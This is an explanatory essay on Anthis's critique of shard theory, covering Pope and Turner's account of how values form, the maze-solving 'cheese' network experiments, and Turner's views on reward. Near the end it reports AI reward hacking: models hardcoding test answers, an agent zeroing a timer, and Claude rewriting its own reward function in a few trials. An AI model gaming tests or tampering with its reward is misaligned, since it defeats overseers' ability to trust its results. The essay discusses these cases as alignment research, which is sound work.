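# Jacy Reese Anthis on shard theory as hunch, question, theory and insight

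## What shard theory claims about how values form

In November 2022 Jacy Reese Anthis posted *Unpacking Shard Theory as Hunch, Question, Theory, and Insight* on LessWrong, a forum that covers AI safety among other topics. Anthis is a researcher in machine learning and human-AI interaction who co-founded the nonprofit Sentience Institute. Shard theory is an account of how values form in people and, by extension, in AI systems. Anthis argued that the name covered the four things in his title, and that its developers had so far built something closer to a language than to a theory. He still called the work exciting, and wrote mainly to make sense of it.

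Quintin Pope and Alex Turner developed shard theory. Filan (2023) introduced Pope on the podcast AXRP as a PhD student at Oregon State University, and Turner was then a postdoc at the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) in Berkeley. From July 2022 they published a series of essays on the theory, collected in the sequence *Shard Theory* (Pope, Turner and colleagues, 2022). Filan described the question behind the essays as whether a superhuman AI will pursue one goal ruthlessly and coherently or have a jumble of desires that switch on in different contexts.

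### Training, reward and the human example

Alignment means getting an AI system to pursue what its designers or users want. This is difficult partly because nobody writes a modern system's aims into it line by line. Engineers start with a neural network, a very large set of adjustable numbers, and an automatic procedure adjusts them until the network does well on its training tasks. In reinforcement learning, a numerical signal called reward drives the adjustments, making the computations that preceded the reward more likely to recur in similar situations. Credit assignment determines which computations to strengthen. The result of training is a policy, the trained network (or, more abstractly, the rule) that turns what the agent observes into actions.

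If a person presses a reward button each time a robot puts trash in a bin, the robot should end up with a policy that puts trash in bins, at least in rooms like the one it trained in. Its behavior in other rooms, or once it is clever enough to think about pressing the button itself, depends on what formed inside it during training.

Pope and Turner thought people were the best available evidence on that point, since humans are the only general intelligences known to have developed human-compatible values. *Shard Theory: An Overview* (2022), by Team Shard, a group in the SERI MATS training programme, compares the brain to an AI system in training. The subcortex, the part of the brain beneath the cortex, acts as the trainer and gives reward through circuits that the genome fixes. The neocortex is the network being trained. Asking how a person's values would change with different reward circuits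 or a different upbringing is then nearly the same as asking what alignment researchers want to know about AI. Turner granted one limit to the comparison. Brains and artificial networks may have different inductive biases, meaning they may tend towards different solutions to the same problem, so a process that works in people could still fail in a machine.

### Three assumptions and a pouch of juice

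Pope and Turner set out the account of people in "The shard theory of human values" (September 2022). It rests on three assumptions about the brain:

- The cortex starts out largely random. Genes lay down its overall plan and its learning rules, but the local wiring begins close to chance, as in an untrained artificial network.
- The brain does self-supervised learning. It predicts its own sensory input and corrects itself when the prediction fails, for instance by guessing what lies at the edge of vision before the eyes turn to look. Over time this builds a world model, an internal picture of what is where and what leads to what.
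- The brain does reinforcement learning. Hardwired circuits release reward, and credit assignment strengthens the thoughts and actions that led to it. The authors suspected that the basic mechanism is crude and that people learn to improve on it.

Their worked example, which they call speculation, is a baby with a pouch of apple juice. It assumes a hypothetical reward circuit, specified by the genome, that fires when the taste buds register sugar and the baby is hungry. The baby happens to grab a pouch in front of her and sips, the circuit fires, and credit assignment strengthens what led up to the sip. She acquires something like a reflex to move her arm towards a juice pouch in the middle of her visual field. She cannot yet act on juice that is out of sight, because nothing in her head represents it.

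This changes once she has a world model. One day she represents the juice as behind her, happens to turn round, and sees the pouch, which triggers the old reflex. This time the reward also strengthens her tendency to turn when she believes the juice is behind her. After many such episodes she has a cluster of dispositions to turn, reach and sip, each of which depends on her beliefs about where the juice is. Pope and Turner call this cluster a juice-shard. In general, a shard is a learned influence on decisions that becomes active in contexts like those in which it was reinforced. A single component, such as "if the pouch is in front of me, grab it", is a subshard.

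The *Overview* suggests that credit assignment could be as crude as strengthening everything that ran in the last thirty seconds, minus whatever was already running just before. Such a rule would strengthen much besides the useful computations. Random twitches would get some of the credit but would fade, since they don't reliably lead to more sugar. Computations tied to things that do accompany sugar, such as a bright red disc or a cry that brings an adult with a lollipop, would keep gaining strength. The learner therefore ends up with many overlapping values, each tied to something that accompanied reward in training, rather than a single goal.

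These values all act through one body. A baby who keeps turning back and forth between the juice and a friendly adult reaches neither, and learning tends to remove this indecision. Pope and Turner use "bidding" as a metaphor for how shards together determine a plan. An active juice-shard raises the probability of plans that, according to the world model, end in drinking juice, and perhaps lowers the probability of others. The chosen plan depends on which shards the situation has activated and how strongly.

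According to shard theory, the juice-shard favours plans that lead to juice, which is different from favouring plans that trigger the sugar circuit. The computations that got the baby juice were about a pouch and did not involve the circuit, so credit assignment had no thought about the circuit to strengthen. An adult who loves juice might learn that a wire in her brain would trigger the circuit directly (wireheading), but her world model would also predict that she would drink less juice afterwards, so her juice-shard would count against using it.

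Shard theory is less clear about how much of a mind each shard is supposed to have. Pope and Turner deny that shards are full subagents. The *Overview* goes further than they do, describing large shards as scheming and negotiating with one another and the smallest as little more than reflexes. These are different pictures of a person, so a prediction that follows from one may not follow from the other.

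Shard theory claims that the same process explains adult values. CHAI's *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022) highlights the example of friendship. A friend's smile triggers reward, and credit assignment strengthens the thoughts that led to it, such as the decision to tell a joke. A friendship-shard grows as a result and is most active when the friend is nearby. Pope and Turner argue that most people would ruin their shoes to save a child drowning in front of them, but would not send the same sum to save a distant one, because the relevant reinforcement mostly happened face to face. They also explain why a shopper might avoid the sweets aisle. A person with shards has reason to avoid seeing the sweets, since the sight would activate a shard that leads them to buy some, whereas an agent with one fixed set of preferences would simply decide whether to buy them.

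Explanations of this kind are easy to come up with after the fact, so the authors tried to show that shard theory doesn't fit every claim. They invented the claim that tall sunflowers make people timid and pointed out that the theory doesn't support it, because no plausible history of reinforcement would produce such a shard. They also reported a real experiment on the sunk cost fallacy in pigeons, whose result seemed to go against the theory.

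### What genes cannot reach

In the juice story, the genome supplies only a simple sugar detector. In July 2022, Turner, who posts as TurnTrout, had argued in "Human values & biases are inaccessible to the genome" that the genome could not supply much more.

He started from the engineering problem of building an AI that values trees. The trained network will presumably contain some concept of a tree, but nobody knows before training which circuits will encode it, so nobody can write a program in advance that reads off how many trees the AI believes there are. The same problem applies to the genome and the brain. If the cortex learns from scratch, a person's concept of death will form in no predictable place, so the genome cannot wire up a circuit that fires at thoughts of death and produces fear. Turner drew the same conclusion about circuits for noticing a sunk cost, a rival's higher status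 or a thought about one's family. But the genome can connect a circuit to cells whose location it does fix, such as those in the retina, so a crude detector of cute faces that releases reward seemed to him entirely possible.

One possible reply to the argument is that concepts form in regular positions relative to each other, with edges in one area, shapes in the next and people in a predictable place beyond that, so a genetic circuit could find the concept of a person by its location. Turner answered that people blind from birth develop dramatically different functional areas, so the circuit would miss their concept of a person and they should lack any concern for others that depends on it. Since they don't lack that concern, he concluded that no such circuit is mainly responsible for it.

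The reply is a good argument against that particular circuit, but it doesn't rule out every other route. Turner first put the chance that evolution had found some way to detect thoughts about other people below 4%. After talking to the AI researcher Richard Ngo, he raised his estimate to about 8% for genetic access to several interesting mental events. He lowered it to 3% in August 2022 and raised it to 30% in October 2024. The last change followed the discovery of gradient routing, a training technique that controls which parts of a network learn from particular data. If engineers can do that, genes might conceivably do something similar with regions of the cortex.

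Even if the argument holds, it leaves a puzzle. A person who regrets sending a drunken text seems to undergo some sort of penalty, yet no gene can detect an embarrassing text message. Pope and Turner wrote that they did not really understand how the brain works out the penalty. Others doubted the premise, and *The heritability of human values* (October 2022) used behaviour genetics to argue against it.

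### What reward does to an agent

Turner made the general case for the wireheading point in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022). He disputed the idea that a well-trained agent will want reward, which many readers infer from a standard textbook's description of reinforcement learning as learning to maximise a numerical reward signal. He defined a reward optimizer as an agent that reliably chooses reward without completing the task over completing the task without reward. For example, it would choose the reward of eating pizza without the pizza over eating pizza without the reward.

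Turner gave the example of someone eating pizza with friends. The taste releases reward, and credit assignment strengthens the thoughts that led to the bite, such as that friends are fun, the shop is close and the slice is near the person's mouth. If the person had instead been thinking "this will activate my reward circuitry", credit assignment would have strengthened that thought, and enough repetition could produce a reward optimizer. But the most direct way to become one is to already be making decisions for the sake of reward, and Turner saw little reason to expect that of a robot whose thoughts during training had been about trash. Once the robot understood what the button does, it would have a reason not to press it, since a robot that cared about button presses would put away less trash.

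Proofs that certain learning algorithms arrive at a reward-maximising policy seem to conflict with this view. Turner replied that the proofs' conditions don't hold in practice. Value iteration, for example, keeps an estimated value for every situation and passes a large reward backwards, step by step, to the situations that lead to it. If the theorem applied to people, everyone would seek out a sufficiently rewarding drug, even one on the other side of the world. Real agents don't explore that thoroughly, because an agent that tried every action at least once would quickly kill itself.

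He also addressed the argument that training selects for agents that get a lot of reward. He agreed that it does, but if reward comes only at a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, then training selects just as strongly for agents that reach the goal and for agents that reach red objects. Evolution selected for genetic fitness and produced people who mostly care about other things. Being selected for getting reward therefore doesn't imply wanting it. This doesn't establish which of the other candidates an agent will end up wanting, which a designer would need to know.

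The essay also discusses designers, many of whom treat a reward function as a statement of how good each outcome is. Turner preferred to think of it as a reinforcement schedule that "chisels cognitive grooves" into the network. He advised people to ask what kind of thinking a given schedule builds, instead of looking for a reward function that would be safe to maximise.

In September 2023, Turner added a note restricting the essay to model-free policy gradient methods, which adjust the policy directly from the rewards it receives and do not plan with a model of the environment. In 2025 he added that he had not understood in 2022 what pretraining does to a language model. Such a model has already been trained on text about reward before reinforcement learning begins, so it may well have reward-focused thoughts that reinforcement learning can strengthen. He no longer endorses the part of his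 argument that assumed otherwise, but he still forecasts that ordinary training will not produce reward optimizers.

### One name for several things

These essays all appeared under the heading of shard theory, but they cover different subjects. The juice story is about people. The essay on reward is about trained agents and, as Anthis noticed, never uses the word "shard". CHAI's summary presents shard theory as a theory of human values, while the *Overview* calls it a research programme about reinforcement learners in general, including both people and AI models.

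Pope and Turner had anticipated the problem. In the September essay they separated the shard theory of human values from a shard "paradigm/theory/frame" of AI alignment, which studies how values form in deep learning. They disliked the use of the name for lessons drawn from either one, and proposed calling those lessons "insights from shard theory". Their use of three terms for the AI half suggests that they had not quite decided whether it was a paradigm, a theory or a frame.

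Anthis took the passage making this distinction to mean that nothing about AI alignment counted as shard theory proper. Turner replied under the post that he hadn't meant this. He conceded that the meaning of "shard theory" depended on context. If he told colleagues he was working on shard theory that day, they would correctly assume he meant AI, but a sentence beginning "shard theory predicts that humans" would be about people. He added that he found even this explanation somewhat ambiguous.

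## Anthis's argument that shard theory was not yet a theory

Anthis had read several of these essays and found the details interesting, but he couldn't quite see the big picture, partly because he was used to "theory" meaning a falsifiable generalisation of data. Scientists typically state such a theory near the start of a paper, as a sentence, a list, an equation or a diagram. He acknowledged that theories vary greatly in precision, and gave Newton's three laws of motion as a precise example and the philosopher Keith Frankish's illusionism, which holds that consciousness is an illusion, as a broad one.

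Anthis also had a difficulty with alignment research in general. Researchers talked about solving alignment before the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do roughly all the intellectual work people can, but they had not agreed on a formal statement of the problem. He suspected that for any proposed solution, perhaps more than 10% of the users of the Alignment Forum, a site for technical work on the subject, would think it didn't even pose the problem the right way. He wondered what a theory in such a field should aim for.

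Anthis thought statements of the problem that apply once AGI exists were less controversial. One example is a threshold for how much of what people value must survive. He thought such a statement was less useful than one that applies before AGI exists, presumably because a threshold lets people judge an outcome without telling a designer how to reach it. A threshold also wouldn't end the disagreement, because some people want human values to stay as close as possible to their current path and others think that aim is false or confused.

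If nobody agrees on the problem, a research programme has to supply its own, and readers need to distinguish that problem from the proposed solution. Anthis offered his division of shard theory as an exercise in making this distinction.

### From hunch to insight

He divided shard theory into four components:

1. The Shard Hunch is that the human brain is a general intelligence, that its intentions and behaviour are reasonably well aligned with its many shards of value, and that something similar might work for AI.
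2. The Shard Question has two parts. How does the brain ensure alignment with its values, and how can people use that information to align an AI with its designers' values?
3. The Shard Theory is a statement of the form "the brain ensures alignment with its values by doing A, B, C".
4. The Shard Insight is a statement that people can align an AI by doing X, Y and Z, where those steps carry over from the theory.

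The Hunch is a reason to ask the Question. The Theory answers the part of the Question about brains, and the Insight uses that answer for the part about AI. Anthis was excited that, with this outline, he could read each new essay as filling in one of the letters. The outline also makes it easier to see where the work could fail. The Theory might be right about brains and the Insight still wrong, for instance if artificial networks learn differently from brains.

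Anthis illustrated the Hunch with a passage from Turner's retrospective on his PhD, which describes how Pope brought Turner the idea in 2022. It grew out of questions such as why neuroscientists don't wirehead themselves. Evolution can't have bred an aversion to wireheading specifically, because the nearest things in the ancestral environment were psychoactive drugs and masturbation. Pope wanted to know how evolution had aligned people in a way that held up in circumstances so unlike those in which they evolved.

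Within a few days, Turner's gut feeling was that Pope was broadly correct. He gave this only about a 5% chance of being a direct and reasonably short path to solving alignment, but he thought 5% was worth staking some reputation on. "Hunch" is a good word for a belief held that way. But the passage consists mostly of questions, so the Hunch and the Question are less distinct than a numbered list suggests.

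The commenter Shmi objected that the Question assumes the brain is aligned with its values. In Shmi's view, a person's values are independent at best and often contradictory, and their apparent coherence is a rationalisation. Shmi's examples were people with addictions, who take drugs they don't want to be on, and Shmi writing a comment instead of making money.

Anthis replied that alignment doesn't require satisfying every value, which is almost always impossible. He added that values often agree, as when the wish for enjoyable experiences and the wish to satisfy hunger both lead to a tasty meal. He had in mind a low bar that people can meet, such as filling a container with water without causing the kind of disaster Mickey Mouse causes as the sorcerer's apprentice in *Fantasia*.

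Anthis granted that the answer depends on what counts as a value. If the value is reproduction, a craving for sugar is a kind of misalignment, but if the craving is itself the value, people are arguably well aligned. This is a bigger problem for the Question than he acknowledged. If any stable pattern of behaviour can count as a value, the brain is aligned with its values by definition and there is nothing left to explain.

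### Filling in the letters

Anthis gave examples of what the letters stand for. A, B and C are the three assumptions in Pope and Turner's September essay, about random initial wiring, self-supervised learning and reinforcement learning. X and Y are the arguments in Turner's essays on reward and on the genome.

These examples don't fit his definitions well. A, B and C should explain how the brain keeps behaviour in line with values, but the three assumptions describe how the brain learns anything, including bad habits. The explanation begins only with the story about juice and credit assignment that Pope and Turner build on them. X and Y should be things people can do to align an AI. The essay on the genome is about what genes can't specify in a brain, so by Anthis's definitions it belongs with A, B and C. The essay on reward comes closer, since Turner advises designers to ask what kind of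 thinking a reward schedule builds, but he doesn't give them a schedule that builds any particular value.

Other statements by shard theory's developers fit the four roles better, and each calls for a different sort of evidence.

Pope's thought about neuroscientists can serve as the Hunch, which needs only enough support to justify the research. It would be more plausible if people generally kept their values as they learned more about their own brains, and less plausible if people with easy access to their reward circuits mostly gave up everything else. Drug addiction is a partial example of people doing that.

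A good candidate for the Question, from *Shard Theory: An Overview*, is how a person's values would change with different reward circuits or different experience. A question can't be shown to be false, but this one helps with AI only if the answers carry over to artificial networks. The evidence to look for is therefore whether similar changes in reward and experience lead to similar changes in what brains and networks come to value.

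The summary at the top of Pope and Turner's September essay is a candidate for the Theory. According to it, human values are "sets of contextually activated heuristics" that grew out of crude reward circuitry, rather than a hugely complicated set of drives that genes hard-code. If so, people with much the same reward circuits but different histories of reinforcement should end up with different values. A complex value that appeared in everyone regardless of their history, with no simple reward behind it, would be evidence against the claim.

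A plan from Team Shard, *The Shard Theory Alignment Scheme*, comes closest to an Insight. It has three steps:

- Master the theory of how values form in trained intelligences.
- Build tools for examining a model's values through its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out on the way to an answer.
- Use both to instil a chosen value in a powerful language model, such as niceness or corrigibility (roughly, a willingness to accept correction).

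Researchers would then work on the rest of the alignment problem with that model's help. The plan's author adds that this is "easier said than done, of course". To support the plan, someone would have to pick a value, use the theory to design the training, and find that the model acts on the value in situations unlike its training. Since the plan begins with mastering the theory, it can't get far until someone fills in A, B and C.

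### A language for stating theories

Anthis thought it was too early for shard research to focus on the falsifiable, non-trivial claims that would make up an actual theory. He saw the work so far as mostly the development of a language in which someone could eventually state one. He thought Pope and Turner's own words "paradigm" and "frame" suited the work better than "theory", though they were less specific than "language".

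Anthis compared shard theory to two developments in the study of causation, the statistician Donald Rubin's potential outcomes and the computer scientist Judea Pearl's directed acyclic graphs. Both let researchers state causal claims clearly enough to test them.

Suppose 200 people have headaches and 100 of them choose to take a tablet. Two hours later, fewer of those who took it have recovered, so the tablet looks harmful. But the people with severe headaches were more likely to take it, and these invented figures look different once the two kinds of headache are apart:

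| Headache | Recovered with tablet | Recovered without tablet |
|---|---|---|
| Severe | 40 of 80 (50%) | 6 of 20 (30%) |
| Mild | 18 of 20 (90%) | 64 of 80 (80%) |
| All | 58 of 100 (58%) | 70 of 100 (70%) |

In Rubin's notation, each person has two potential outcomes, Y(1) if they take the tablet and Y(0) if they don't. Each outcome equals 1 if the person recovers and 0 if they don't. The tablet's effect on that person is Y(1) − Y(0). Nobody can observe both outcomes for one person, so researchers try to estimate the average effect, E[Y(1) − Y(0)].

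Pearl's method represents causes as arrows. Here one arrow runs from severity to taking the tablet, one from severity to recovery, and one from the tablet to recovery. If severity is the only thing that affects both whether people take the tablet and whether they recover, the graph implies that researchers should compare people whose headaches are equally severe. In that comparison, the tablet raises the recovery rate by 20 percentage points for severe headaches and 10 for mild ones. Half the people have each kind, so the average effect is 15 points.

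Someone who thinks the tablets don't work can now state that claim exactly by leaving out the arrow from the tablet to recovery, though neither notation shows whether the claim is true. The graph without that arrow implies that, among people with equally severe headaches, those who took the tablet will recover as often as those who didn't. The figures of 50% and 30% count against that prediction. Anthis hoped shard research would eventually let people state and test claims about values in the same way.

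He applied the same idea to Turner's essay on reward and a reply to it by Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher. Anthis thought the exchange was better read as an attempt to find the most useful definitions of "reward" and "optimization" than as a claim and a counter-claim. He saw some hand-waving in these discussions, and some people talking past each other.

This seems right about part of the dispute. "Reward" can mean the number a training algorithm uses or the event that produces it, such as a button press, so two people who agree about everything a robot will do might still disagree about whether it "optimizes" reward. Better definitions wouldn't settle the rest, because people who accept Turner's definition of a reward optimizer still have to find out whether training produces such agents.

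### Whether "shard" was the right word

Anthis also came to think that the idea of a shard was less central than he had supposed. He wrote that one could replace "shard" in the September essay with "value" in the dictionary sense and lose very little meaning, and that the essays on reward and the genome don't use the word at all. He wondered whether "Brain-Inspired Alignment" would be a clearer label, at least until the research produced a central concept.

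The replacement works well enough for the baby, since "she values juice" conveys most of what Pope and Turner say about her. It works less well for the shopper who avoids the sweets aisle. In the ordinary sense, she values sweets equally wherever she is, but the explanation depends on an influence that is weak in one aisle and strong in the next.

Turner had suggested "shard" because he thought values depended on context in this way. He adapted the word from "shard of desire", a phrase used by the AI-risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky. Turner liked the comparison with a crystal, which can grow and looks slightly different from each face.

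Anthis noted that Pope and Turner's definition was "unintuitively broad" and thought that making it precise would be important to building the theory. This is hard to reconcile with his proposal, because swapping the words changes the meaning if their definition is broader than the dictionary's.

His new label, "Brain-Inspired Alignment," also has problems. Pope and Turner took ideas such as credit assignment from machine learning, applied them to people, and then brought the results back to AI. The label describes only the last step, and it would also fit brain-based approaches that have nothing to do with shards.

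### Illusionism and the missing definition

Anthis's standard for a theory is reasonable, but it isn't clear that illusionism meets it. To do so, some possible observation would have to show that consciousness is real. The obvious candidate is a person's own experience, such as pain, but illusionists expect the same reports of pain as everyone else, since they think the illusion produces those reports. Particular accounts of how the brain creates the illusion may be testable, but the bare thesis doesn't seem to be. Newton's laws are testable, and physicists have found that they break down at speeds close to that of light.

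The example takes up one clause of a short post, and Anthis may have meant only that theories can be very broad. Still, if illusionism counts as a theory, Pope and Turner's summary of human values should too. It makes a general claim about people at the top of their essay, about where Anthis said readers usually find a theory. Evidence also bears on it, since a critic had already used behaviour genetics to dispute its account of what genes supply. Turner himself kept revising his estimate of whether genes can reach learned concepts, which only makes sense for a claim that could be true or false. Anthis's verdict therefore looks too strong on genes and learning.

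His argument was stronger when applied to shards themselves. When someone leaves an arrow out of a causal graph, fixed rules determine what the data should look like. Pope and Turner had no such rules for shards. Suppose a baby with a juice-shard crawls towards an adult and ignores the juice. A shard theorist can say that her adult-shard outbid her juice-shard, and could have said the reverse if she had gone for the juice. Neither explanation could have been shown to be wrong, because the only way to tell how strong her shards were was to watch what she did.

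Other readers had the same difficulty. One complained that words such as "motivations" were undefined, so it was hard to tell whether a shard could simply be a subagent with its own utility function (a numerical ranking of outcomes). Another asked whether "sharding" was a way to describe what neural networks do in terms people can understand, or a claim about what kind of network does the valuing, and pointed out that neural networks often learn context-dependent things anyway. If every network counts as a collection of shards, shard theory is a language, as Anthis thought. To make it a theory, someone would need to describe a network that isn't made of shards, so that researchers could check which kind they had.

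The comparison with Rubin and Pearl is therefore generous to shard research in 2022. Their notations had definitions that let other people calculate consequences. The vocabulary of shards was closer to everyday talk of causes, which is useful but leaves people free to mean different things by the same word. Anthis, however, said only that the language was under development. The *Overview* was more ambitious and claimed that researchers could immediately test some of shard theory's confident predictions in modern reinforcement learning agents.

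## Turner and Pope's replies and the predictions they offered

Turner accepted much of Anthis's complaint in a reply under the post. He wrote that he and Pope had chosen the word "shard" carefully, but that calling the present version a "theory" may have been a mistake, partly for the reasons Anthis gave. He said shard theory did not yet make precise predictions, but he thought it already made some informal ones, and he offered one about mazes.

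His correction about scope also mattered for testing, because some of the alignment insights in the AI half of shard theory were not claims about shards. His example was the essay on reward, which makes general points about alignment in deep learning but doesn't necessarily predict that a trained network contains separate, context-dependent influences. An experiment could therefore support the essay without settling whether shards exist.

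Shmi objected that the Shard Question assumes brains are aligned with their values. Anthis replied that a question can't assume its conclusion because it has no conclusion. This doesn't help much, since asking how the brain ensures alignment still presupposes that it does. Another reply, from shard theory's side, replaced "values" with what the word stands for. The question then becomes how the genome, in a setting such as modern Western culture, reliably produces friendship-shards, the influences on decisions that lead people to help their family and friends.

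This is a better question. People help their friends, so there must be an answer, and nobody has to decide first whether the brain as a whole is aligned. The question also works for Shmi's example of addiction, because researchers can ask separately where the craving comes from and where the wish to quit comes from. But it leaves more work for the AI half of the programme, because knowing how friendship forms wouldn't by itself tell a designer how to produce friendship without the craving.

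### A mouse, some cheese and a corner

Turner's prediction concerned an agent trained by reinforcement learning to solve mazes, starting on the left with the exit somewhere in the right half. Turner expected the agent to learn separate tendencies, rather than a single goal of reaching the exit that it would pursue by search in every maze. One part of the policy would favour moves to the right and, if the exit had been red in training, another would favour moves towards red things. In a new maze, the agent would competently go to a red square if it saw one and go right if it saw nothing red.

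He soon had a chance to check something similar. Lauro Langosco and colleagues had trained networks to steer a mouse through mazes to a piece of cheese, and Turner's group examined one of the networks. The group posted its first results in March 2023 as *Understanding and controlling a maze-solving policy network*, and Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) followed in October with a fuller analysis under the same title. Members of the group recorded their own predictions during the project and invited readers to do the same before seeing the results.

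The network has 3.5 million parameters and takes a small image of the whole maze as input. The mouse always starts in the bottom left. In training, the cheese was on a random free square in the 5×5 region at the top right, and reaching it gave a reward of 10. After 200 million steps across 100,000 mazes, the mouse reliably reached the cheese. The researchers then put the cheese anywhere in the maze. The mouse sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes ignored it and headed for the top-right corner.

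So the corner corresponded to "right" in Turner's prediction, and the cheese to the red exit. The results fit his broad claim well. They fit his simple rule, that the agent goes to the red thing whenever it can see one, less well, because the mouse passed by the cheese even when it was in view, in one maze from three tiles away. The broad claim was also not very risky, because Langosco and colleagues, who first released their research in 2021, had already reported that such agents can head for where the cheese used to be.

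The newer question was whether anyone could predict which way the mouse would go. Mini and colleagues looked at decision squares, where the path to the cheese and the path to the corner divide. They sampled 10,000 mazes and kept the 5,239 that had a decision square and had the cheese outside the training region. Always guessing that the mouse would reach the cheese was right 71.4% of the time. They then fitted a logistic regression, a formula that estimates a probability from a few measurements, and checked it on mazes they had held back. It was right 82.4% of the time, using three distances:

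- the straight-line distance from the cheese to the top-right corner
- the number of steps from the decision square to the cheese
- the straight-line distance from the decision square to the cheese

In the first analysis, the distance from the cheese to the corner mattered most. The mouse would go four squares out of its way for cheese near the corner, but not two squares for cheese further away. A natural explanation under shard theory is that all the reinforcement for going to cheese happened near that corner.

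The straight-line distance to the cheese is a more interesting test. An agent that just wants its reward soon should care how many steps it has to take, not how close the cheese looks through a wall. Before the project began, Turner had proposed checking whether visual closeness mattered after accounting for the number of steps, and it did. But it didn't help in some regressions on a second set of 10,000 runs, and the researchers didn't know why. They had also expected the mouse to be less drawn to cheese when the decision square was far from the corner. Their first regression showed the opposite, which they later attributed to a statistical artefact.

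This partly answers the complaint that a theorist can only tell how strong a shard is by watching what the agent does. Here the estimate came from the layout of the maze, and it could have proved useless on the held-back mazes. It was still wrong in about one maze in six.

### Editing the network

If the mouse has a cheese-shard, some part of the network should implement it. About halfway through, the network has 128 channels, each a 16×16 grid of activations (the numbers a network computes as it processes an input). The researchers found eleven channels whose activations were high wherever the cheese was.

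They tested these channels by swapping in values from a different maze. If the channels carry only the cheese's location, a swap between mazes with the cheese in the same place should change nothing. Across 200 mazes, such swaps changed the most probable move at the decision square in 11% of cases, compared with 40% when the other maze had its cheese somewhere else. The channels therefore mostly carry the cheese's location, along with a little other information.

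The researchers could also often steer the mouse to a spot in the maze by setting the matching activation, one of 32,768, to a high value. This worked more reliably in the upper right than elsewhere. They measured success by the typical probability of each correct step on the direct path to the target. In 13×13 mazes, the average was 0.647 when they edited one channel and 0.695 when they edited all eleven. Moving the real cheese worked better than either edit, so the network must have other ways of tracking the cheese.

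In a second method, the researchers ran the network on the same maze with and without cheese and subtracted the activations without cheese from those with it. With only two activations, (1, 3) with cheese and (0, 2) without, the difference would be (1, 1). Subtracting this "cheese vector" as the mouse moved through the maze made it mostly ignore the cheese, but adding it had no effect. Adding a similar vector for the corner drew the mouse there, but subtracting it did not keep the mouse away. Subtracting the cheese vector while adding the corner vector produced both effects, which fits the idea that the two tendencies are separate.

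It is less clear that these edits changed what the mouse wanted. Peli Grietzer, one of the researchers, suggested that subtracting the cheese vector hides the cheese from the network. That would explain why adding the vector did nothing, since the network already detected the cheese. A reader asked why the group described one channel as part of the mouse's motivation when it might only encode a belief about where the cheese was. The group answered that any motivation must eventually reduce to simple computations, and that different channels seemed to encourage cheese-seeking under slightly different conditions.

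Only the second half of that answer supports shards. Successful steering doesn't show that an agent has several goals, because an agent with a single goal would also change course if someone hid the cheese or moved its apparent location. A later extension of the work to mazes with several targets, *How does an agent with multiple goals choose a target*, found that the network chose between them mainly by suppressing and releasing regions of its spatial map, rather than by developing specialised channels. This makes it harder to assume that each goal will have its own identifiable circuit.

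One of the researchers summed up the project in a comment: "we looked for 'shards', and (I think) found them". But the March post warned that it was "not quite" right to describe the mouse as having a cheese-shard and a corner-shard. In some mazes the mouse went to neither place, and the group had at first dismissed these cases as exceptions. A shard theorist can always add another shard to explain an exception, so the theorist needs to say in advance where the new shard will be active.

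### Whether other accounts predict the same mouse

A commenter on the March post argued that the result counted against the view that training selects whichever policy gets the most reward, with the network's built-in tendencies only deciding between policies that get equal reward. Going to the corner doesn't get the most reward, because the cheese could be anywhere in the 5×5 region, so a policy selected for reward should always go for the cheese. Another commenter doubted that anyone held this view, since it implies that training would nearly always select a network that memorised its training mazes.

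A simpler reply is that a policy that heads for the corner and switches to the cheese once it is close would have collected all the reward in training. Selection for reward is therefore consistent with what the mouse learned, but also with other policies. Shard theory predicted the behaviour better than that, but so would the ordinary expectation that networks behave most reliably on inputs like their training data. The effect of visual closeness might also occur without shards, because the network's early layers pass information only between neighbouring parts of the image, which may let nearby things influence each other more easily.

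A sharper test would use a case where the accounts lead to different predictions in advance. One critic predicted that by the time agents reached human-level capability, if not earlier, treating them as consistently pursuing outcomes would predict their behavior better than shard theory. They asked whether the maze result would hold for DreamerV3, an algorithm that learns a model of its environment. If a mouse trained that way nearly always went to the cheese, the original result would look more like a limitation of simple agents than a fact about how values form.

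### Pope's case for copying the process

When Pope discussed shard theory on AXRP in June 2023, he gave a reason for studying people that doesn't depend on mazes. He thought the best way to align an AI was to have it form values, as far as possible, by the same underlying process as people. He compared this to copying a painting. A photograph reproduces the colours more exactly, but a person who paints a copy may also reproduce the texture or smell without knowing that these mattered. Human values presumably have features that nobody has thought to specify, and he hoped that copying the process would reproduce some of them.

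Filan objected that a camera gives much finer control over the things one can measure. Pope answered that the comparison failed there because no rival to deep learning could yet do much. He also saw evidence that the processes were already similar. He mentioned a new method that applied human preferences throughout a language model's pretraining instead of only at the end, which he thought made models even more like brains.

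Pope's argument also implies a testable prediction, though a less definite one than Turner's about the maze. If Pope is right, models trained in ways more like human learning should agree with people more often about things the models weren't trained on. Finding similar learning rules wouldn't be enough to confirm this, since two students can learn in the same way and come to want different things.

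He also distrusted introspection as a guide to how minds form, though he allowed that it provides some evidence. A person looking inward, he said, observes the product of learning, not the learning itself. His caution applies to shard theory too, since its stories about friends and sweets are persuasive largely because readers recognise themselves in them.

### Reward hacking and two forecasts

Turner's most precise predictions came later and concerned reward. By 2025, language models often scored well through unintended solutions, such as hardcoding the answers to a programming test, and people asked him whether this refuted his 2022 essay. He nearly agreed, and drafted a post conceding part of the point, but then decided that the essay had never been about such behavior.

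In Turner's view, the term "reward hacking" covers two things. Specification gaming means scoring well through an unintended solution, as in the hardcoding example. Reward optimization means trying to raise the reward signal for its own sake, for instance by rewriting the reward function to always return the largest possible number. He argued that nearly all the observed cases were specification gaming, and that he had predicted only the absence of reward optimization. Posting as TurnTrout, he had made the same reply about an earlier experiment, whose model he described as optimizing for things like passing the tests.

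One commenter described an AI that was supposed to make a function run quickly but instead overwrote the timer so that it read zero. Another thought this was still specification gaming, because the timer is an input to the reward function, much like a camera, but agreed that some cases would be borderline.

Turner's evidence came from *Sycophancy to Subterfuge*, a 2024 study in which Anthropic tried to gradually lead its model Claude to modify its own reward function. By his count, Claude did so in 8 of 33,000 trials, far less often than an agent that reliably preferred reward to everything else should have. Turner acknowledged that the study measured only tampering. A model could choose all its ordinary actions for the sake of reward and never touch the reward function, and he knew of no reliable way to test for that. Even a model that writes about getting "higher reward" may just mean doing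 well.

Turner's new understanding of pretraining had led him to drop one argument from 2022, that a desire for reward would have to take hold early in reinforcement learning, before the agent knew what reward was. He had another reason to think reward optimizers more likely than before, which was that models may have read so often that clever AIs seek reward that they come to act the part. He still expected ordinary training not to produce one, and set conditions for two forecasts:

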